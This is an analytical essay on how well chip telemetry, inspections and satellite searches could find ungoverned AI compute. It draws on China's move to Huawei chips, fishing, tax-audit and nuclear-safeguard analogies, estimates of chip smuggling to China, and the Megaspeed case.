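Fear of foreign control was the public reason in 2025, and some of it was probably sincere. CNA attributes the Hong Kong stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on US technology. But UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that senior Chinese officials were insulted when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while publicly questioning the chips' security. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic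 chips was a traitor. If this account is right, the security concerns were at least partly a pretext. Officials may also have worried much more about losing access to the chips than about telemetry from them.

There is little public evidence that Chinese companies turned down Nvidia's chips to hide what they were doing. Mostly they wanted the chips and could not get permission. CNA reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier.

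The chips that Chinese firms gave up in 2025 were ungoverned. Nvidia had not yet announced Fleet Intelligence when Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20, and in December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had still only demonstrated its location software in private. A company that bought Huawei chips instead of H20s was therefore replacing one ungoverned chip with another. At most, it was avoiding telemetry that it expected Washington to demand later.

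China's experience is good evidence that a government can take most of a national market away from a foreign vendor within a couple of years, whatever individual companies prefer. A verifier who relied on that vendor's telemetry would then have almost no data from the country. Banks and hospitals would disappear from the data along with any secret training run, so the missing Chinese clusters need not be riskier than average. But the verifier couldn't correct for their absence by giving more weight to the Chinese clusters that still report, because there would be hardly any.

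The Chinese record can't show how an owner who is free to choose responds to telemetry. Better evidence would come from countries where Nvidia's requirement applies but the government has no chip industry to protect. If neoclouds there gave up Nvidia's chips after the requirement began, industrial policy would be an unlikely reason. These countries would also provide a much better test than China of a concern reported by Transformer, that a tracking mandate could start an international exodus from American technology.

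### What it costs to leave

Anyone who wants to leave Nvidia has to accept weaker chips. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman put the 16-bit speed of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at about a third of that of Nvidia's B200. In UDN's figures from July 2026, Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best. A developer can make up some of the difference by linking more chips, but then needs more electricity and a network fast enough to keep them all busy.

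Software is a further obstacle to switching chips. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, appeared twelve years after CUDA, and developers have complained of bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes. Huawei has had to send engineers to large customers to help them convert their code. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware.

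Huawei's AI chips are also in short supply. UDN reports a July 2026 estimate that Huawei would ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2025 but still far below demand. About half would be from its new Ascend 950 series. Even on the generous assumption that each chip matched an H100, Huawei's output for the year would be 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

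Chinese factories cannot easily make up the shortfall. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of the advanced chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, worked, against 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce worldwide, and the United States tightened controls on selling it to China in December 2024. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, partly for this reason. Huawei's Ascend 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, and the listed price of the newer 950DT passed 250,000.

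These high switching costs make frontier training less likely to move off Nvidia chips, but they do little to stop someone who needs only a few hundred chips. At the prices CNews gives, 100 Ascend 910Cs would cost about 11 million yuan, or $1.6 million, and a buyer could probably find that many even in a shortage. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. They would cost about $6 billion at the listed price and make up more than a tenth of Huawei's estimated shipments for 2026. A secret project on that scale would have to compete for chips with China's best-known companies.

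DeepSeek's example shows that large developers can move some of their work off Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the company optimised V4, the model it released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and software, and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia. UDN quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as telling investors that the hardware and software of Chinese chips were fine and that the only problem was producing enough of them, which he expected to ease in about five years. If he is right about the software, leaving Nvidia will become much easier as new factories open. But DeepSeek's own practice is better evidence than his statement to investors, and Inc. Russia reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained their models on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mainly for inference.

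Large training runs, which a verifier most wants to see, have stayed on Nvidia's hardware, while ordinary chatbot traffic has moved to Huawei's. This is almost the opposite of what the selection argument predicts. But the verifier gains little from it, because many of the Nvidia chips in China are too old to report data or arrived by unofficial routes.

Avoiding telemetry can be easier than switching to Huawei, because an unenrolled Nvidia chip runs CUDA as well as an enrolled one. Chinese buyers pay a high price for unenrolled chips because they can't easily buy them legally. But an American company that wants to keep its computing out of Nvidia's data can buy new chips and not install the telemetry agent, at no extra cost. Only a customer whose supply depends on enrolment has to weigh up Huawei's weaker chips, software and limited supply.

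### Renting a governed chip

A barred user may not need to move to ungoverned chips. A Chinese developer that rents from a data centre in Southeast Asia gets Nvidia's best hardware, keeps its CUDA code and needs no import approval from Beijing. Investors seem to think many developers have done this. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year.

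Renting reduces the selection effect. In another invented example, 20 barred developers need large clusters. Of these, 14 rent from neoclouds enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, and the other 6 run their own ungoverned chips. Governed chips therefore serve 70 per cent of the barred developers, whereas only 40 per cent of risky clusters were governed in the earlier example. But the telemetry omits tenants' names, so a verifier with no other information can't tell these 14 clusters from other busy ones. If the neoclouds' customer records correctly identify half of these tenants, the verifier finds 7 of the 20 developers. Better records could raise that to 14 without any change to the chips, but the verifier would still have to search for the 6 ungoverned clusters.

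World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, relaying CNBC, reports that Nvidia has begun asking cloud companies for assurances that restricted firms will not use their chips remotely. It is unclear how well these assurances will work, because a cloud company can only vouch for customers it has correctly identified, and it loses business whenever it turns one away.

The checks could also bring back the selection effect. Barred developers have had little reason to avoid governed chips while neoclouds were willing to rent to them. If the checks succeed, these developers will have to buy Chinese chips, get Nvidia chips from unofficial suppliers, find a less careful neocloud or do without. Suppose 10 of the 14 tenants move to ungoverned chips and the other 4 give up. The number of barred developers using AI chips falls from 20 to 16, but the verifier can no longer see any of them.

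Data centres that already serve restricted customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence under the remote-access rule. If Chinese demand for Huawei chips and the unofficial price of Nvidia chips both jump soon afterwards, many of the customers who lost access have probably switched to those chips. But even a large jump would not show that they objected to the telemetry, because American rules will have shut them out.

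## How far other monitoring systems missed what they were looking for

Nobody can yet compare data from governed chips with a full account of what the other chips are doing. Researchers or inspectors have made that kind of comparison in fishing, taxation and nuclear safeguards. In each field, the routine record covered only part of the activity, and a second source of information eventually showed what was missing.

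### Fishing vessels that do not broadcast

Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). The system exists mainly to prevent collisions, but Global Fishing Watch has used the broadcasts to map fishing since 2012. Fernando Paolo, who works there, says in Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024) that his team suspected its maps were missing a lot of activity, but did not know how much or where. A verifier with data only from governed chips would likewise not know how much computing it was missing, or where.

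Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used radar images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 to find ships missing from public tracking data. Ships appear on radar as bright spots, at night and through cloud, whether or not they are broadcasting. The researchers trained neural networks to detect the ships, estimate their length and judge whether each was fishing. They then compared the results with 53 billion AIS positions broadcast by ships, and counted any ship that matched no broadcast as not publicly tracked.

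Between 72 and 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from the public AIS tracking data, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers. At the midpoints of the published ranges, fishing vessels made up about 45 per cent of the 63,300 vessels at sea in these waters at any moment, but only about 23 per cent of those in the AIS data. The AIS data therefore understated fishing's share by about half, for the same reason that the verifier in the 1,000-cluster example understated the share of risky clusters.

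The record was also wrong about where people fish. AIS data alone suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but about 70 per cent of the fishing vessels that the radar detected were in Asia. In the Mediterranean, the broadcasts suggested that there was more than ten times as much fishing in European waters as in African waters, but the two sides were fairly even. Studying the broadcasting vessels in more detail would not have revealed either mistake.

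Many of the missing vessels were not breaking any rule. Whether a vessel must carry AIS depends on its country, size and activity. Satellites receive the signals poorly in some crowded coastal waters, and some governments restrict access to data from receivers on shore. Paolo and colleagues note that most of Asia's untracked cargo and energy vessels were in areas of poor reception, so many of them may have been broadcasting.

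There are also signs of the selection effect. In recent years, the largest known cases of illegal fishing and of forced labour at sea involved fleets that mostly did not use AIS. Researchers who knew that the official record was incomplete had earlier found a great deal of illicit fishing east of North Korea, but the radar showed that most of the undisclosed fishing around the peninsula was on the western side, where the density of fishing vessels was the highest in the world from 2017 to 2019. Fishing there peaked each May, while China's own waters were closed to fishing, and fell by 85 per cent when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic.

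The radar misses vessels too. To find out how many, the researchers took ships that had broadcast an AIS position within two minutes of an image and checked whether the radar had detected them. It had detected more than 95 per cent of those over 50 metres long and about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but far fewer of the smaller ones. Small boats are also less likely to carry AIS transponders, so the true untracked share is probably higher than the published one. A verifier could similarly test a method of finding hidden AI clusters on clusters whose locations are already known. The test would overstate how well the method works if the owners of the unknown clusters had hidden them more carefully.

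The share missed also varies widely by place. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* that non-broadcasting vessels accounted for about 35 per cent of longline fishing (which uses very long lines of baited hooks) north of Madagascar, but only 10 per cent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. A correction calculated for one area would have been badly wrong in the other.

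### Vessels that switch their transponders off

*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019 for gaps that looked deliberate. It found over 55,000 more than 50 nautical miles from shore, which hid between 3 and 6 per cent of the activity of fishing vessels with AIS. More than 40 per cent of these vessels had at least one such gap. The search could not detect vessels that never broadcast, because they leave no AIS record.

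Some of the gaps in transponder signals look suspicious. Gaps were common where refrigerated cargo ships loitered, perhaps to take on fish from crews that wanted to avoid being seen, and just outside the waters that countries reserve for their own fisheries. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally.

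But captains have lawful reasons to switch off their transponders. Those fishing for tuna off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea seem to do it to hide from pirates, and trawler captains to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. One of the areas with the most gaps in transponder data is off Alaska, where American trawlers also carry a separate government tracking system that they cannot legally turn off. In another case, a vessel switched off its main transponder but left on one attached to its fishing gear, which revealed that it had transferred fish to a cargo ship during the gap. Both vessels turned out to have permission, although they had behaved as smugglers would.

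Most activity that monitoring systems miss may not be deliberately hidden. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes unseen fishing activity mainly to technical causes, such as low satellite coverage. Vessels that had intentionally disabled their transponders accounted for only 11 to 16 per cent of it.

The 6 per cent that deliberate gaps hide is much smaller than the three quarters of fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues could not find in the AIS data. The figures cover different waters, and fishing vessels far from shore are much more likely to carry AIS. Even so, a study of gaps cannot detect vessels that were never in the record, because they leave no gaps in it. Nvidia's data would likewise contain no gap for a cluster that had never enrolled.

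These studies have changed what governments can find out more than they have changed the rules for vessels. Paolo and colleagues have released their data for free, so a coastal state can look for vessels in its waters that are not broadcasting their positions. Welch and colleagues suggest that their map of gaps could show where stricter AIS rules and enforcement would help.

### Danish income that nobody else reports

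Employers and banks routinely report much of people's income to tax authorities, which makes it risky for taxpayers to leave that income out. For the rest, the authorities have to rely on what taxpayers report.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. According to the working-paper version, taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported, but on 37 per cent of the income that they reported themselves. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income.

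On these figures, Danes evaded tax on about 2 per cent of their income overall, and almost seven eighths of that evasion was in the 5 per cent of income that no third party reported. This is close to the invented example in which governed chips held 95 per cent of the world's computing capacity but more than 90 per cent of undeclared training took place on the other 5 per cent. In practice, then, a rare violation can be concentrated in the small part of a population that nobody else reports on.

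The cause is different, however. In the chip example, violators move to hardware that does not report. Most Danish employees can't turn their salaries into unreported income, so they pay the tax. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low rate of evasion in advanced economies mainly to third-party reporting, and much less to moral reluctance to cheat. Monitoring can therefore reduce violations as well as displace them, and it will reduce more of them when the alternatives are poor. The 0.3 per cent still doesn't measure how honest Danes are about the rest of their income.

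Third-party reporting depends on the reporter being independent of whoever it reports on. A neocloud that reports on its tenants resembles a bank that reports on its customers, although the neocloud has a commercial reason to keep its tenants. A developer that owns its data centre has no third party to report on it, so it would be reporting on itself unless data from its chips could prove what they were used for.

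### Offshore accounts that random auditors missed

The American tax authority also audits some taxpayers at random, but its experience shows that random selection isn't always enough. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025, revised from work first published in 2021) examined random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that 4 to 5 per cent of income went unreported across most of the income distribution, but less than 1 per cent in the top 0.01 per cent. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution* points out that a naive reader would conclude from this that the rich evade very little tax.

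The researchers could test this because of a crackdown that began in 2008. The US government took legal action against foreign banks, which handed over records of Americans' hidden accounts. It also ran a disclosure programme that let people who came forward pay penalties and avoid criminal prosecution. The researchers drew up two lists of people who had probably been evading tax: about 50,000 who joined the programme, and about 32,000 who reported an account in a tax haven for the first time between 2009 and 2011.

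Some of these people had already been randomly audited. Auditors had checked whether 98 members of the disclosure programme were properly reporting their foreign accounts, and flagged fewer than 5. They made the same check on 41 people who later reported a tax-haven account for the first time, and again flagged fewer than 5. They did no better with a broader group of 187 people who later reported foreign accounts of any kind, though some of those audits took place before auditors specifically checked for such accounts.

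These samples are small, and they exaggerate the failure somewhat, because anyone the auditors had caught would have had nothing left to disclose. But nearly 7 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent of earners appear on one of the two lists, far more than the random audits would suggest. Ordinary targeted audits covered only about 17 per cent of these earners each year, yet they found unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2 per cent of what the whole group owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05 per cent.

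The audits missed income that did not appear in the records auditors examined. An auditor with a person's tax return and bank records could find an inflated deduction, but not a Swiss account held through a shell company in Panama. Auditors also missed income from private businesses whose profits count as their owners' personal income, because they usually examined the owner's return but not the business's. When the tax authority audited a random sample of 4,515 such businesses directly, for 2003 and 2004, it found they had left out about 20 per cent of their net income, about five times what the audits of individual owners had uncovered.

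Random inspection of AI chips could fail in the same way. In the earlier example, visits to 20 of the 61 ungoverned clusters gave a reasonable estimate of the total number of risky ones. If the inspector could recognise only one risky cluster in ten, because the owner shows a harmless program during the visit or the tenant is a shell company, those 20 visits would find no risky clusters about two times in three. The inspector would then estimate that the world had only the 8 already known from the governed data. Visiting all 61 clusters would identify about one of the 12 risky ones on average.

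Statistical correction may not fix the estimate. The US tax authority estimates how much its auditors miss by comparing auditors who handle similar cases. The method assumes that the best auditors find everything. Guyton and colleagues argue that this assumption is too strong for offshore accounts, which almost no auditor detected. If every inspector of AI clusters lacked the same information, their results would agree closely, and a verifier could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

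Using random audits alone, the researchers estimated that the top 1 per cent accounted for 11 per cent of all unreported income. When they allowed for offshore accounts and private businesses, that share rose to between 21 and 44 per cent, depending on their assumptions. Their estimate of total unreported income rose by only 11 to 29 per cent.

The government tackled offshore evasion mainly by getting information from someone other than the taxpayer. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act in 2010, and the tax authority began to receive third-party reports on foreign accounts in 2014. An evader can still try to pass off a shell company as a bank, because the Act's reporting rules do not apply to financial institutions themselves. The authority did much less about private businesses. Its audit rate for them fell by more than 80 per cent between 2011 and 2019, to about 1 in 2,000.

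### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

In the nuclear case, inspectors carefully checked the material Iraq had declared, and the record of it was largely correct. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, so it had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors visited the declared sites, counted and measured the material, and compared the results with Iraq's accounts. In November 1990 they found all the declared reactor fuel in place.

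After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors far wider powers. With help from intelligence agencies and a defector, they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, mainly by using huge electromagnets to separate out the kind needed for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the same complex near Baghdad where inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear fuel.

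The earlier inspectors had missed it largely because, in practice, they checked that declared material was where it should be. Iraq's agreement with the IAEA covered all its nuclear material, and the agency could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information with which to look for anything undeclared. Inspectors therefore had good evidence that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete.

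After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from declared, safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it. Inspectors correctly found that the fuel was still in place that November, but they did not know what Iraq planned to do with it. Iraq admitted to the programme only in 1995, after a senior official defected. By then, inspectors had had their wider powers for four years, so even unusually good access did not quickly produce a complete account.

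The IAEA responded by looking for undeclared activity as well as checking declared material. Its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, certain nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and check environmental samples, such as dust from a wall, for traces of enrichment. They combine what they find with satellite images, trade records and other information to judge whether the declaration is complete.

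Under an AI equivalent of the Additional Protocol, a country or company would declare its ungoverned chips and unfinished data centres as well as its enrolled GPUs, and inspectors could visit buildings it had not declared. But countries choose whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA has its widest access in countries that agreed to give it. The selection problem can therefore return at the level of whole countries.

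### Traces and factories

None of these fields is a close match for monitoring AI chips. Paolo and colleagues could count fishing vessels because there is almost nothing on open water to hide a ship. A satellite image shows a data centre's roof but not its chips, and a few hundred chips could fit in an ordinary office building. Small size was also a problem for the radar study, which missed most boats under 15 metres.

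Nuclear material is easier to trace than computing. Enriching uranium can leave tiny particles that inspectors may find long after the equipment is gone. A training run leaves electricity bills, staff who remember it, a finished model and perhaps some logs, but the owner can delete the model and logs, and the chips will look much the same as chips that ran a chatbot. An inspector who arrives late may therefore have far less evidence than the IAEA would.

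The tax comparison is weakest for a firm that owns its chips. Hidden money usually has to pass through a financial institution before its owner can spend it, so a government can question that institution. Once a firm has its own chips and electricity, it can train a model without involving any other company.

The supply of chips is much easier to track than that of boats or income. Fishing boats can be built almost anywhere, and no central record shows how many exist. People create new income every day. Even uranium comes from mines in many countries, and Iraq built much of its enrichment equipment itself. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, in a small number of factories that nobody could hide. With its production records and those of its customers, a verifier could start from close to a full count of existing chips. Paolo and colleagues had to estimate the number of ships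 from satellite data. The chip count would leave out those that SMIC makes for Huawei unless China agreed to share the figures, and it would not show where any chip went after the first sale.

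## How much AI compute lies outside monitoring, and whether it can be found

Almost all of the world's AI computing capacity is ungoverned, but most of it is not hidden. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service would cover only about 1 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, even if every GPU under it were a B200. Much of the rest belongs to large American companies, and a regulator could ask them how much they have. Chips that change hands after the first sale are much harder to count, and researchers have put the most effort into estimating how many are smuggled into China.

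### Diverted chips and resold chips

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the amount smuggled twice, once from cases of diversion and once from the Chinese resale market.

Epoch listed public allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips, while two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the total computing capacity. In one, US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100e. In the other, press reports suggest that about 50,000 GPUs belonging to the Singapore company Megaspeed are unaccounted for, which adds about 111,000 H100e.

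Epoch then reduced these figures, because an allegation can be false and a diverted chip may never reach China. The Super Micro indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million of servers got there, though other passages suggest at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. Epoch therefore let the amount vary between half and all of that total, and let Megaspeed's contribution vary between none and all of the missing GPUs. It also applied an overall reduction for inaccurate reporting, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

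For its resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States blocked the H20 and the Financial Times found one reseller that had sold almost $400 million of chips. Epoch also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, and scaled up the total to include buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

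Epoch averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to diversion, and reached a headline estimate of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. Several cases appear on both of Epoch's lists, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider. Epoch could not use capture-recapture on the lists because press reports rarely identify individual chips.

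The median estimate of smuggled compute is roughly a third of China's total computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. By Epoch's figures, China had acquired a little over a million H100 equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a fifth of its capacity at the low end of the estimate's interval and nearly three fifths at the high end.

### The detection rate

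The diversion estimate depends mainly on one assumption, the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have found:

total diversion = detected diversion ÷ share detected

The next table applies this to the 282,000 alleged H100e. The last column first applies simplified versions of Epoch's discounts. These assume that three quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of Megaspeed's missing GPUs reached China, then cut the resulting total by a fifth for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 153,000 H100e.

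| Share detected | Total from all allegations (H100e) | Total after discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

After discounts, detection rates of 80 and 10 per cent give results very close to the ends of Epoch's diversion interval, so most of its width seems to come from uncertainty about the detection rate.

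Epoch gives its range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The median is about 25 per cent in both, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate. But it matters for any argument that smuggling is modest, because the lowest plausible total is about a third higher if the upper limit is 60 per cent.

The 25 per cent figure comes partly from research on other crimes. Epoch cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, and considers these a better guide than drug smuggling because diverting chips also involves financial fraud. It adds that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but detection rates differ greatly between kinds of tax evasion, which a single rate doesn't show. When random audits covered 98 Americans with hidden foreign accounts, the auditors flagged fewer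 than 5 of them.

Assuming a constant detection rate also works badly when a few cases dominate the total. Without the Super Micro case, the alleged total would be half as large. An analyst who assumed 25 per cent detection would therefore have estimated about half as much smuggling before that case became public as afterwards, although the number of chips in China was the same. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that US authorities say they have charged 17 people in six separate chip-smuggling investigations. With so few cases, a seventh could easily change the estimate again.

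### How independent the estimates are

Two earlier estimates look broadly similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. Epoch converted all the figures to H100e, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

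| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Starts from the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000 for the two years. Epoch's total is higher in H100e mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer, faster models.

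These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. ChinaTalk took its starting point from CNAS, and Epoch took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS too. CNAS and Epoch also rely on many of the same news stories. For example, one smuggler's $120 million order for 2,400 chips is part of CNAS's evidence and appears on both of Epoch's lists. If Chinese vendors exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three estimates could be too high.

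CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls this information patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the Super Micro case, or about 90,000 at black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high.

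The gap makes it less likely that smuggling involves only a few thousand chips. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips. The records could also miss a lot of smuggling. Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys, and these would not appear as servers in either country's figures.

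### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to count the chips of even one well-known company. Founded in 2023, it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves a gap of about 50,000.

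The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, a weak source that summarises Bloomberg's report. These records could count a server twice if it entered one country and later moved to the other. Nvidia's figure comes from visits, which could miss servers that Megaspeed had not yet installed. Jensen Huang told senators that such computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, The Korea Times reports.

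Nvidia could have settled much of this by publishing what it found in Megaspeed's warehouses. Crypto News Navigator reports that an Nvidia official said the company had inspected the warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number of GPUs in storage matched the number missing. Finding 50,000 in storage would account for all the missing GPUs, but finding only 5,000 would leave 45,000 that could be in China, in someone else's data centre, or listed in the records by mistake.

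Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, said on 12 November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. It did not disclose how many GPUs it owns or which models they are. The inventory would be most useful if it listed serial numbers, which investigators could compare with suppliers' sales records.

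Nvidia has become less certain that its chips are not being diverted to China. In November 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had found "no diversion" to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In his December 2026 testimony, he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent reports raised further questions and Nvidia was still investigating.

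By the time of Huang's 2025 remark, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* gives the US government's timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. Yet Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chips may have come from other suppliers, since Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware points out.

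When US authorities described the case on 16 November 2026, they had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed. A week later, they put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported any hardware, and the country's prime minister says there is no evidence that it did. Until someone accounts for the 50,000 GPUs, they could add anywhere from zero to 111,000 H100e to an estimate of smuggling.

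### From owners to buildings

Researchers can trace most of the world's AI chips to an owner, but only a small share to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100 equivalents, since the total and China's share both match Epoch's estimates in that unit. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including small known companies and unknown owners.

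Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The remainder probably also includes many smuggled chips, because Epoch's figure for Chinese ownership leaves them out.

By contrast, Epoch has identified the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million H100e. Epoch looked only for very large data centres, so the other 85 per cent is not necessarily hidden.

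Epoch AI relies heavily on news reports, company documents and building permits to find data centres, and a permit often gives the precise address. It then studies satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and follows the construction over time. The images therefore often confirm a site already found through documents. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing power.

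### The ten-megawatt claim

Koopmanschap and Barten make the stronger claim that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. A cluster of that size could almost reach 10²⁶ operations in a year of training.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the claim relies on a single piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites.

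This is good evidence that detection at 10 megawatts is possible, but weak evidence that it is reliable. A classifier that recognised 30 out of 30 large data centres, for example, could still miss one in ten elsewhere. A worldwide search would also produce false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of buildings would produce 1,000 of them in a country with 100,000 candidate buildings, and someone would have to rule out each one.

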